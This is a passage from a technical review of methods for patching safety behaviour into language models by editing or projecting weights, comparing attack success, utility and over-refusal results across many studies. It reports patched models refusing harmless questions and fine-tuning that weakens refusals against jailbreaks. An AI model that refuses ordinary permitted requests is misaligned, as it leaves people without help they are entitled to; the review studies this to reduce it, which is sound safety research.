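| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51% | 22% | 0% | 56.9 → 55.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48% | 9% | 3% | 69.1 → 69.3 |

This success depends on editing a single, well-chosen image token. On InternVL3.5-8B, editing two tokens lowered the attack success rate from 3% to 1%, but the MM-Vet-v2 score fell from 69.3 to 45.4. Editing three tokens stopped every attack but lowered the score to 19.7. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, editing one random token also stopped every attack but reduced the score from 56.9 to 10.4. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses from extra tokens to over-refusal. The edit probably ties refusal to something that ordinary images also contain.

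The preservation term's effect was too weak to prevent these collapses, probably because its stored inputs come from Wikipedia text and hardly represent the directions that image tokens use. Anyone patching a model for images should therefore also store inputs from ordinary images.

### Projecting every training step

Projection also works with training. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply it to reinforcement learning and call the method NSPO. A classifier called Llama-Guard-4 rates the safety of the model's answers. Before each step, NSPO multiplies the gradient of every edited matrix by $P$:

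$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,(\nabla_W J)\,P$$

Here $J$ is the safety loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $PK_0 = 0$, repeating this step never changes the outputs for the stored inputs. To first order, each step lowers the loss by $\eta\lVert(\nabla_W J)P\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the projection can slow safety training but not reverse it. For example, if the gradient is $(3, 4)$ and the protected input is $(1, 0)$, the projection reduces this decrease from $25\eta$ to $16\eta$.

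These equations assume plain gradient descent. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's step separately, which can push the update back into protected directions unless the developer also projects the final step.

Niu and colleagues store inputs from 1,000 examples of general instructions, mathematics and code, and treat eigenvalues up to $5 \times 10^{-4}$ as zero. Raising the number of examples from 500 to 2,000 improved utility but made the model less safe, because more stored inputs leave fewer directions free for the edit. Lowering the cut-off had the same effects. Choosing which inputs to protect therefore involves the same trade-off between safety and utility as choosing a mask.

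To see what the projection adds, they also trained the models without protection and with the usual KL penalty, which discourages answers that were improbable under the original model. Unprotected training made the models safe but reduced their general abilities. The KL penalty preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety, while NSPO largely kept both. This is good evidence for projection over the KL penalty, but it is less informative about elastic weight consolidation. The KL penalty acts on answers to the safety prompts, and training needs to change those answers, whereas elastic weight consolidation's Fisher penalty would protect ordinary answers if calculated on ordinary data.

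### Adding ordinary data to the training loss

The simplest protection is to train on ordinary examples alongside the safety data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The second term measures the whole model's answers, so it can detect damage that arises when changes in several layers combine. It can also repair that damage in later steps, whereas a projection can only help prevent it. But the developer needs suitable data, must process it throughout training, and must also tune the weight $\mu$. Safety methods often include such a term. For example, *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains several independent refusal mechanisms into a model, takes a utility dataset and a weight for it as inputs.

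Niu and colleagues compare NSPO with BFPO and W-DOOR, two methods that mix in ordinary data. The table also includes training on safety preferences alone. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer.

| Training | Llama-3-8B: HarmBench attack success | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B: HarmBench attack success | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
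| None | 7.5% | 75.4% | 96.2% | 13.8% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| Safety preferences only | 5.7% | 62.6% | 93.6% | 18.3% | 80.7% | 94.5% |
| BFPO | 4.2% | 78.3% | 97.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% | 95.2% |
| W-DOOR | 2.8% | 71.1% | 91.6% | 0.5% | 57.9% | 76.0% |
| NSPO | 0.2% | 76.4% | 93.2% | 0.5% | 82.0% | 94.3% |

BFPO preserved utility best and improved GSM8K scores on both models, which a projection could do only as a side effect. But it reduced attack success much less than NSPO did. W-DOOR made Qwen as safe as NSPO did on HarmBench, but the model lost 24 points on GSM8K, so including ordinary data doesn't guarantee that abilities survive.

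NSPO has the best balance of safety and other abilities in the table, but this doesn't show that projection works better than adding ordinary data. NSPO learns from a classifier's ratings of the model's own answers, while the other methods learn from fixed pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning was very effective for safety even without protection. A fair test would add ordinary data to the same reinforcement learning in place of projection. NSPO's stored mathematics examples also come from GSM8K, which makes that benchmark a favourable test. But scores on MMLU, which wasn't a source of stored inputs, changed by at most 0.15 points on either model.

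The largest loss was a 2.9-point drop in Llama's AlpacaEval score. The main results include no over-refusal benchmark, and the stored inputs were not chosen to cover borderline questions. NSPO may therefore protect arithmetic well but still make the model refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a process.

### Protecting answers to borderline questions

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a projection to reduce over-refusal directly. The researchers investigated why a model refuses borderline questions even when its training data includes helpful answers to them. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they found that the gradients for harmful examples resemble one another and concentrate in a few directions. These gradients are also more similar to those that would train the model to refuse borderline questions than to those that train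 it to answer them. Learning to refuse harmful requests can therefore make the model more likely to refuse borderline ones too.

Their method, GOAL, trains selected layers on harmful, borderline and plainly harmless examples. If $Q$ projects onto the main directions of the harmful gradients, GOAL changes the gradient $g$ of each borderline example to

$$\tilde{g} = g - Qg$$

and leaves the other gradients as they are. It also adds a contrastive loss, which pushes the model's final internal values for harmful and borderline prompts apart.

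When a model is trained on both refusals and borderline questions, the formula protects the refusals more clearly than the answers to borderline questions. GOAL leaves the gradients from harmful prompts unchanged, so they can still push borderline prompts towards refusal, and the helpful answers and the contrastive loss have to counteract this. Chen and colleagues considered weakening these gradients but rejected the idea because it could make the model less safe.

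GOAL reduced over-refusal by up to 14.03% more than the second-best method, in relative terms, and its advantage in safety was up to 1.20%. If the second-best method answered 70% of borderline questions, a relative gain of 14.03% would mean answering about 80%. However, the training data already included borderline questions with helpful answers. EVA and NSPO could also add such questions to their stored inputs.

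### Why projection suits weight edits better than steering

Projection protects ordinary prompts because a weight edit multiplies the input, and the product is zero if the input has no component in the edited directions. Steering adds a vector instead, so the same argument doesn't automatically apply.

DNAlign adds a vector $u$ to the model's final internal values and makes $u$ orthogonal to the values produced by neutral prompts. This changes the logits by $Wu$, where $W$ is the matrix that turns the final values into logits. The change is generally not zero on a neutral prompt, so the method depends on its learned controller to keep $u$ small when no correction is needed. *AlphaSteer* (2025) applies the null-space constraint to the matrix that calculates the steering vector from the input, so the vector is close to zero on protected prompts. The reasoning behind AlphaEdit then applies again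 without any change to the stored weights, but the model has to do the extra calculation every time it generates text.

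## Do the selected weights really carry the safety behaviour?

An increase in the number of harmful requests a patched model refuses shows that changing the selected weights was enough to produce that increase. Stronger claims, such as that those weights hold the model's safety behaviour, require separate tests.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Editing these weights works | The edited model refuses more harmful requests |
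| Other weights would not work as well | The same edit to a comparable set of other weights has less effect |
| The selection doesn't depend on the data | Different calibration prompts lead to the same weights |
| No other weights could do the job | Every edit that leaves these weights alone fails |

Safety Enhancement Tuning and circuit-restricted arithmetic both increase refusals, which is good evidence that editing selected weights works. That may be enough for someone patching a model, since a patch can be useful even if other weights would have worked equally well. Someone who wants to explain how a model refuses, or to lock its "safety weights" against later changes, also needs the stronger claims to be true.

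### Locating a fact didn't show where to edit it

The best-known challenge to this kind of reasoning comes from research on editing facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, to test whether it helps to edit a fact in the layer where the model stores it.

To locate a fact, they used causal tracing. GPT-J completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original feed-forward outputs in a few neighbouring layers, leaves the rest of the run noisy, and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

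$$E_\ell = \frac{p_{\text{restored at }\ell} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If restoring the layers around layer 6 raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5, and those layers would appear to carry much of the fact.

Hase and colleagues compared this effect with the success of ROME, which writes a new fact into one feed-forward layer, on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If location mattered, ROME should have worked best on facts that tracing had placed in the edited layer. At layer 6 the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

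ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was clearest in an artificial task where the edited model had to give the right answer to the same noisy input that tracing uses.

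Perhaps many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. Each layer adds its output to the same running total, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. A successful edit at a suggested location therefore doesn't show that the location was necessary or even the best choice.

These experiments show that locating a behaviour and finding the best place to change it are separate problems, so an editor has to test an importance score by editing the weights it selects. The experiments concern facts and whole layers, whereas a safety patch usually targets refusals and much smaller units, so they don't show that importance scores are useless for safety.

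### Do different prompts lead to the same weights?

If a model keeps its safety behaviour in a fixed set of weights, the choice of harmful prompts shouldn't affect which weights an editor finds. Li and colleagues tested this with ten datasets for each selection method. One was the dataset from the method's original paper, and the other nine were samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of harmful questions and answers. They measured agreement by intersection over union, which divides the number of weights in all the selections by the number in at least one:

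$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}$$

Two lists of 100 weights that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. The table gives the results for all ten selections together. Each method's range covers three or four models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several thresholds.

| Method | What it selects | Overlap | Overlap after subtracting utility weights |
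|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Safety neurons | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Entries of a LoRA update | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

NLSR trains a low-rank update to make the model safer and selects the largest entries of the update's two matrices. The disagreement may be smaller than its overlap of 0.01 on Mistral-7B suggests, because different pairs of matrices can multiply to give the same update.

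#### How low is an overlap of 0.28?

The lowest SNIP overlap is 0.28, for the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-13B-Chat. This means that of every 100 weights that appeared in at least one dataset's selection, only 28 appeared in all ten. If the safety region were fixed, the overlap would be 1.

That overlap is still far above chance. If the 1% of weights selected for each dataset were random, a given weight would be in all ten selections with probability $0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$ and in at least one with probability $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. The expected overlap is the ratio of the two, about $10^{-19}$. Even in a model with 13 billion weights, we would expect no weight to be in all ten selections.

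A ten-way overlap is also a strict measure, because a weight that misses the cut-off on a single dataset drops out of the intersection. Suppose each list has 100 weights, with 80 shared by all ten lists and 20 found in no other list. The union then has 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 weights, so the overlap is only 0.29, although any two lists share 80% of their weights. If each weight outside the common core were instead in nine of the ten lists, a core of only about 30% of each list would give a similar overlap. An overlap of 0.28 is therefore compatible with a common core of about 30% to 80% of each list.

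The selections may agree for reasons unrelated to safety, though. All ten datasets consist of questions in English, and SNIP and Wanda both multiply by the weight's magnitude, which doesn't depend on the data. Ranking by magnitude alone would give a perfect overlap of 1. Wanda's other factor is the size of the input, which probably varies less between sets of English prompts than SNIP's gradients do. This could explain why Wanda's selections agree more.

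Subtracting the utility weights helps separate the two kinds of agreement. With a threshold of 1% for both safety and utility, Wanda's overlap on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.57 to 0.31, a larger drop than SNIP's. Removing a random half of the weights from consideration would have left the overlap about the same, so the weights all the datasets agreed on were especially likely to matter for ordinary instructions too.

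#### How much the content of the prompts matters

Nine of the ten datasets come from the same source, which makes overlap more likely. For safety neurons in Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time and recalculated the overlap without utility weights. The overlap fell by 3.3% when the last addition was another sample from PKU-SafeRLHF, but by 23.7% when it was the dataset from the original paper. The overlap would probably be lower than the table suggests if all ten datasets came from different sources.

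They also built datasets that each covered a single type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar content led to more similar selections, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. These are rough estimates, based on the ten pairs of five datasets, and some of the SNIP correlations could be due to chance. For safety neurons the correlation was much weaker, between 0.12 and 0.28. An editor who uses SNIP on prompts about drugs will therefore probably miss some of the weights that prompts about violence would have selected.

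Li and colleagues compared the selections of weights, not the effects of editing them. They present their results as evidence that the selections are inconsistent, not as proof that the methods don't work. Two selections with few weights in common could still produce equally good patches.

#### Whole layers

The fourth method in the comparison, SafeLayer, looks for a block of consecutive "safety layers". It first finds the layers where the model's internal values for harmful and harmless prompts begin to diverge. Li and colleagues reproduced this step on four models, and the divergence began in about the same layers across all ten datasets.

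SafeLayer then locates the block's exact boundaries by scaling the weights of candidate layers and counting how many harmless questions the model refuses. If the block is real, refusals should peak when the scaled layers match it. Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the published counts, and the peaks moved when they changed the questions. They found peaks with the upper boundary at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 on Llama-2, and at layers 13, 16 and 28 on Llama-3. The layers where these models begin to distinguish harmful prompts were therefore much more consistent than the layers whose scaling changed refusals most. Research on facts found a similar gap between the results of tracing and editing.

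### Stable rankings can still be wrong

A score can rank weights consistently across different data and still rank them by the wrong property. Eswar and colleagues tested this on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. With each score, they ranked the model's rows using 8 passages of Wikipedia text and again using 128, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They then applied their deletion test, removing the 30% of rows that each score ranked lowest. The unedited model has a perplexity of 10.6.

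| Score | Correlation between rankings | Perplexity after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, summed over rows | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Integrated gradients and relevance propagation combined | 0.945 | 66 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |

Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that guessed at random would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Deletions based on the two most stable rankings therefore destroyed the model. The magnitude ranking never changes, yet deleting its lowest-ranked rows again did more harm than deleting random ones.

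Integrated gradients was both more stable than relevance propagation and better at finding rows that the model doesn't need, so instability isn't a sign of quality either. The test covered ordinary language, but mean activation was also a poor guide to refusals.

Wanda's selections overlap more than SNIP's, but that alone doesn't make Wanda better at finding the weights that carry the safety behaviour. In the noise test on Llama-3-8B, adding noise to the weights SNIP chose raised attack success slightly more than adding it to those Wanda chose.

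### Would random rows in the same layers do?

Eswar and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more by using relevance propagation to select rows that push it towards compliance, then deleting them. The selected rows are spread unevenly over the layers, so the method might only have found the right layers, and deleting any rows in them would have worked. To check, they deleted randomly chosen rows instead, making three random selections for each type of harm with the same number of rows in each layer as the original selection.

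| Harmful prompts | Rows deleted | Refused, selected rows | Refused, random rows (average) | Refused, random rows (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% | 38.6% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% | 36.0% |
| Adult | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% | 8.0% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The selected rows did far better for every type of harm, so finding the right layers isn't enough. This result is the clearest evidence that other weights would have worked less well, but it comes from one model and one scoring method.

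The comparison probably exaggerates how closely the selected rows are tied to refusal, because deleting random rows damages the model. The unedited model refused 48.8% of the hate prompts, so the random deletions lowered its refusal rate. In the base version of the model, deleting a random 10% of rows raised perplexity from about 11 to more than 20,000. A model that damaged can't write a recognisable refusal, which is enough to explain the rates below 1% for medical and legal prompts.

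The selected rows had an advantage because the score penalises rows that matter for ordinary text. A stricter control would draw random rows of equally low importance for ordinary text from the same layers. If those rows also failed to raise refusals, the selected rows' effect could clearly be attributed to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts.

### Different rows can produce the same refusals

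Relevance propagation and integrated gradients both found rows whose deletion raised refusals, but the rows were mostly different. On all four models and for all five types of harm, the overlap between their top 1% of rows (shared rows divided by all rows in either list) was 3% to 6%. This means about 6% to 11% of each list was also in the other. Two random lists would have an overlap of 0.5%.

Two scores can rank weights differently and still both lead to a successful edit. Suppose ten rows each push the model towards complying with a strength of 1, while the rest of the model pushes towards refusing with a strength of 7. The model complies by a margin of 3, and deleting any four of the ten rows makes it refuse by a margin of 1. There are 210 ways to choose the four rows, and some of these sets have no row in common, so no single row is essential.

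Eswar and colleagues similarly conclude that the rows behind refusal are redundant. They connect this with earlier evidence that several independent directions in a model's internal values control refusal. They say they didn't test whether any of the rows are necessary.

Another possible explanation is that the rows selected by both methods carry most of the safety behaviour. The two methods would share about 800 to 1,600 of the roughly 13,800 rows in the top 1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting only the shared rows in one test and only the unshared rows in another would show whether this explanation is right.

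The scoring method affected the selection more than the type of harm did. On Qwen3-8B with relevance propagation, the selections for hate and crime overlapped by 44.5%, and those for medical and legal prompts by 28.7%. Overlap between these two groups reached 13%, which is still more than the two scoring methods shared for the same type of harm. Agreement between datasets can therefore look quite good when the same scoring method is used for all of them.

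Neither method was better on every model. Integrated gradients raised refusals more than the other method in nine of ten comparisons on Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but the two methods split the comparisons evenly on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. An editor therefore can't assume that the best scoring method on one model will be the best on another.

### Editing the lowest-ranked components

Circuit-restricted arithmetic trains the feed-forward components that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Kasliwal and colleagues also tried training the lowest-scoring components instead. If only the highest-scoring components could produce refusals, this edit should have failed.

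| Model and category | Harmful refused, unedited | Harmful refused, highest-ranked | Harmless refused, highest-ranked | Harmful refused, lowest-ranked | Harmless refused, lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, crime | 34.8% | 88.2% | 1.2% | 91.0% | 12.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, hate | 64.6% | 86.4% | 1.0% | 89.2% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, health | 4.6% | 47.2% | 1.0% | 82.8% | 36.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, legal | 1.0% | 24.4% | 2.8% | 82.0% | 37.6% |
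| Gemma-3-4B, sexual | 8.0% | 93.8% | 4.6% | 84.6% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, crime | 25.4% | 80.4% | 1.8% | 91.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hate | 44.2% | 79.2% | 1.0% | 59.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, health | 11.0% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 21.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, legal | 2.6% | 27.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, sexual | 1.6% | 52.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% | 1.0% |

For crime, training the lowest-ranked components made both models refuse about 91% of harmful requests, slightly more than training the highest-ranked ones. The two sets of components don't overlap, so this is direct evidence against the claim that only training the selected weights could make the models refuse. But training the lowest-ranked components also made Gemma refuse 12.8% of plain harmless instructions and Llama 23.8%.

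The paper's text describes these results differently. It states that on Llama the reversed edit "fails to induce refusal (7.6–21.0%)", but that range leaves out the 91.2% for crime and the 59.0% for hate. The reversed edit raised refusals in all five categories on Llama, though by less than the normal edit in four of them. For Gemma, the text calls the needless refusals catastrophic and gives a range of 12.8% to 37.6%, which leaves out the 1.6% for hate.

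The ranking made no clear difference in Gemma's hate result. The reversed edit refused 89.2% of harmful prompts and eight of the 500 harmless ones, while the normal edit refused 86.4% and five. Gemma's crime result supports the ranking, since the two edits refused harmful prompts at similar rates but the reversed one refused 64 harmless prompts instead of six. Gemma's health and legal results are harder to interpret. The reversed edit refused many more harmless prompts, but it also refused many more harmful ones, so it may simply have been a stronger edit.

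The method's scoring helps explain both its successes and its failures. Training can teach a low-scoring component to produce refusals, but if the component's value is nearly the same on harmful and harmless prompts, those refusals will affect both. On this reading, the ranking matters more for limiting refusals to harmful prompts than for making the model refuse. A control with randomly chosen components would show how much of the method's advantage comes from avoiding the worst ones.

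This also clarifies an apparent conflict with the safety-neuron experiments, in which deleting safety neurons removed most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals. That result suggests that the neurons are necessary for the refusals the model already makes. But an editor may not need to change the same neurons to add new refusals, because training can create those in other parts of the model.

### Does a score know which way refusals will move?

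Anyone who edits a model by deleting weights needs to know whether each weight helps the model refuse or comply. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), who are not the group behind ProSafePrune, tested several selectors for this on Qwen3-14B. For each selector, they deleted rows once to try to raise refusals and once to try to lower them.

Their own selector relies on the Reader, a second copy of Qwen3-14B trained to describe changes to its own weights in words. They first made thousands of small updates to the original model, each teaching it one fact or one habit. They then temporarily added each update to the Reader and trained it to state what the update had taught. The descriptions are unreliable. Even with 100 attempts at each new update, the Reader produced at least one correct description for only 16% of the habits and 2% of the facts.

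The Reader's gradients turned out to be more useful than its descriptions. Chen and colleagues wrote one sentence stating that an update had taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, and another stating that it had made the model more willing to comply. For each sentence $b$, they calculated the gradient $g_b$ of the Reader's loss on that sentence. They kept the 50,000 rows with the strongest link to the sentence, out of about 2.1 million, and ranked these by

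$$D_r = \langle \theta_r,\, g_{b,r} \rangle$$

where $\theta_r$ contains the weights of row $r$ in the original model. They then set the rows with the most negative values to zero.

The unedited model refused 57.9% of 1,253 harmful prompts. Deleting 0.5% of rows raised this to 64.1% when the sentence was about refusing and lowered it to 55.4% when the sentence was about complying. The increase of about 78 prompts is unlikely to be chance, but the decrease of only about 31 is much less certain.

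Most of the other selectors didn't separate the two aims. With set difference, Wanda, random selection, or ActSVD (a low-rank method), the refusal rate usually moved in the same direction for both aims or stayed close to the original. Wanda and ActSVD also produced a lot of garbled text. Gradients from the original model didn't work either, so the Reader's training seems to matter.

This result is expected for Wanda, because its scores are never negative. The comparison leaves out signed attribution scores, such as those Eswar and colleagues used to raise refusals of hate and crime prompts on Llama-3.1-8B by much larger amounts. The failure therefore applies only to the selectors in this test.

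It is also unclear why the Reader's selection works. To first order, setting row $r$ to zero changes the loss on the sentence by $-D_r$. Deleting the rows with the most negative values should therefore raise the loss and make the sentence less likely, the opposite of the aim. Either the printed sign is wrong, or the edits work for a reason other than the one the method assumes. Chen and colleagues identified refusals by fixed phrases and report no refusal rates on harmless prompts for these edits, so part of the increase may come from the model refusing more prompts of every kind.

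## Does a patch survive further patches and further training?

OpenAI trained five major updates into GPT-4o in about a year, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it further. A safety patch is therefore useful in the long run only if it still works after later changes. Most experiments apply one patch and test the model immediately, so there is much less evidence on how long patches last than on whether they work at first.

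### How later changes interfere

Two patches can conflict when their masks overlap. If one patch raises a weight by 0.06 and the next lowers it by 0.04, a third of the first change remains. Two random masks that each cover 1% of the weights would share only 1% of their entries, but masks for related kinds of harm share far more. Eswar and colleagues selected rows for hate and for crime in Qwen3-8B and found an overlap of 44.5%, which means that about 62% of the rows on each list were also on the other.

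Patches can also interfere when their masks have no weights in common. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be two patches and $S$ the model's safety. To second order, their joint effect is

$$E(\Delta_1+\Delta_2) \approx E(\Delta_1) + E(\Delta_2) + \Delta_1^{\top}H\,\Delta_2$$

where $E(\Delta)$ is the change in $S$ from adding $\Delta$ to the original model, and the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of $S$. Suppose each patch alone raises the probability of a safe answer by 0.20, and the last term is −0.08. Together they raise it by 0.32 instead of 0.40. Separate masks don't make that term zero, because a patch in an early layer changes the inputs that a patch in a later layer receives.

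Small changes can also add up. If 100 patches each move a weight by 0.001 in random directions, the weight typically ends up about 0.01 from where it started, but if they all move it the same way, it ends up 0.1 away. Safety patches are probably closer to the second case, since most of them push the model towards refusing. As they accumulate, the model will likely refuse more and more harmless requests.

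Ordinary fine-tuning can also disrupt a patch. Its loss usually depends only on how well the model answers the new task, so nothing in the training keeps the patched weights or their inputs from changing.

### Three SafePatching patches in a row

Zhao and colleagues applied SafePatching, which adds a safety difference and an over-refusal difference, to Llama-2-7B-Chat three times in succession. The patches targeted drugs and weapons, then animal abuse, then misinformation about ethics, law and safety. For each patch, they used 1,000 training examples and 100 test examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions and answers. They trained each patch only on data from its own category, as would happen if a developer discovered the problems one at a time.

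The table gives averages over the three rounds. NPO (negative preference optimisation) trains a model to make harmful answers less likely than under the original model.

| Method | Harmful responses | XSTest refusals | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 24.76% | 8% | 6.01 |
| Reverse training | 3.10% | 27.07% | 2.65 |
| Reverse training with mismatched answers | 3.78% | 18.53% | 3.95 |
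| NPO | 0% | 99.47% | 2.88 |
| SafePatching | 8.38% | 4.33% | 5.99 |

SafePatching removed about two thirds of the harmful responses, roughly halved the needless refusals and left the conversation score almost unchanged. NPO left the fewest harmful responses, but it made the model refuse nearly everything, including 746 of 750 answers (99.47%) over three rounds of XSTest.

The model patched with NPO had already collapsed after the first patch, so its failure doesn't show that damage builds up over successive patches. It gave only four non-refusals in all three rounds, which means it must have refused at least 246 of the 250 prompts after the first patch. In the earlier single-patch experiment on AdvBench questions, the same model refused only 18.8% of XSTest after NPO and scored 5.62 on MT-Bench. The different training data or settings must therefore have caused the collapse.

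The averages also can't show whether SafePatching's first patch survived the other two. Harmful-response rates of 2%, 8% and 15% in successive rounds have the same average as 15%, 8% and 2%. Measuring survival requires testing old categories again. If $h_{t,c}$ is the harmful-response rate in category $c$ after patch $t$, the loss of the first patch's effect by the third round is

$$L_1 = h_{3,1} - h_{1,1}$$

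A rise from 5% to 12% would be a loss of seven percentage points. With 100 test prompts, a rate near 8% has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so detecting a smaller loss would take more prompts.

Repeated patching also makes SafePatching's changes much less sparse. One patch leaves about half of the weights in the edited matrices unchanged, but after three patches only about 12% have never changed. The method also needed new settings, with the over-refusal difference at a strength of 1, five times its value in the single-patch experiment on this model. A developer who repeats the method may therefore have to retune the strengths as well as retrain the differences.

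### Combining patches for two categories

Kasliwal and colleagues tested whether a model can carry two of their circuit-restricted patches at once. They made one patch for sexual content and one for health advice, both from the original model, and merged them. Each category has 500 test prompts.

| Model | Requests | Refused, unedited | Refused, single patch | Refused, combined patch | Share of the increase kept |
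|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Sexual | 8.0% | 93.8% | 82.2% | 86% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Health | 4.6% | 47.2% | 39.6% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Sexual | 1.6% | 52.0% | 32.6% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Health | 11.0% | 34.4% | 28.6% | 75% |

Both categories lost some of their refusals on both models. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute this to interference where the circuits overlap, but their merging rule offers a simpler explanation. Where both patches change a component, the rule averages the two changes. Where only one patch changes it, the rule halves that change. Both cases amount to the same formula:

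$$\Delta_{\text{combined}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{sexual}} + \Delta_{\text{health}}\right)$$

The combined patch contains each single patch at half strength. On Gemma, each patch's strength falls from 2.5 to 1.25, which should reduce refusals even if the two circuits do not overlap.

The combined patches kept 62% to 86% of the increase in refusals, more than the 50% that halving a patch would keep if its effect were proportional to its strength. The single patches may have been stronger than they needed to be, or each patch may have added to the other's effect. The second explanation would fit the earlier SORRY-Bench results, where Gemma's sexual-content patch also made the model refuse most health requests. Testing each single patch at half strength would separate these explanations.

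With the combined patch, Gemma refused only 1.6% of harmless instructions and Llama only 3.0%. With the single patches, the rates were 1.0% and 4.6% on Gemma and 3.4% and 6.2% on Llama. But a weaker patch should cause fewer needless refusals anyway, and the test used the same plain instructions as before, which gave little evidence about borderline questions.

Averaging also becomes less practical as the number of patches grows, because with five categories each patch would have only a fifth of its original strength. Adding the patches at full strength avoids this, but the total change could be large enough to damage other abilities. The experiment covers one pair of categories, two models and one random seed, and it doesn't test training the second patch on an already patched model.

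### What long sequences of fact edits show

Research on correcting facts has tested much longer sequences than three patches. In 2024, Fang and colleagues found that 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B damaged its knowledge of related facts, though much less with AlphaEdit's projection than with the older method MEMIT. In 2026, Suresh and Hariharan found that the projection became less protective after several thousand edits.

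AlphaEdit's cut-off for deciding which directions are free could explain the weakening. Each edit may slightly change the protected outputs, and the limit on the total squared change grows with the squared size of the combined edits. After 100 edits of equal size, the limit is 100 times as high as after one if their directions are unrelated, and 10,000 times as high if they all point the same way.

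These results apply most directly to safety methods that make many small edits with a formula. EVA, for example, ties refusal to particular harmful words. A team that kept adding words as users found new jailbreaks would make a long sequence of edits, much like those in the fact-editing experiments.

The numbers apply less well to SafePatching or circuit-restricted training, where one patch changes millions of weights and a model might receive only a few patches. Thousands of fact edits have thousands of different target outputs, but safety edits often share one, a refusal, so their unwanted effects are more likely to add up in one direction. A model that gradually refuses more harmless requests could pass every test of fluency and factual knowledge, which would make the problem harder to notice than incoherent text.

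When AlphaEdit makes a new edit, it also penalises changes to the outputs of earlier edits. A safety editor could do the same, but would need to store inputs from the harmful prompts that earlier patches fixed.

### Training the weights that matter least for safety

Qi and colleagues propose Safety Preserving Adaptation, a way to fine-tune a safe model for a new task without weakening its refusals. The method ranks the weights by ESI, which estimates how much each one affects safety, and trains only those with low scores. If the gradients of safety with respect to these weights are close to zero, changing those weights should hardly affect the model's refusals.

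As described, the method freezes the most important weights and trains all the others. Qi and colleagues were much stricter in their experiments, training only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on three ordinary tasks: classifying news articles (AGNews), answering medical questions and solving GSM8K mathematics problems. They compared the method with training a random 10% of weights and with RSN-Tune, which uses safety-neuron scores to choose its 10%.

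The table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate rose during fine-tuning, as a range over the nine combinations of model and task.

| Weights trained | Rise on HarmBench | Rise on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 8.8–11.4 | 15.3–17.8 |
| 10% chosen by RSN-Tune | 7.7–9.9 | 13.6–15.6 |
| 10% with the lowest ESI | 0.1–1.1 | 1.7–2.0 |

When Llama-3-8B was trained on AGNews, attack success on HarmBench rose by 0.8 points if only the lowest-ESI weights were updated and by 10.4 points if random ones were. Restricting training to the lowest-ESI weights didn't hurt accuracy on AGNews, which rose from 78.0% to 90.5%, compared with 89.8% for random weights. The pattern is the same in all nine combinations.

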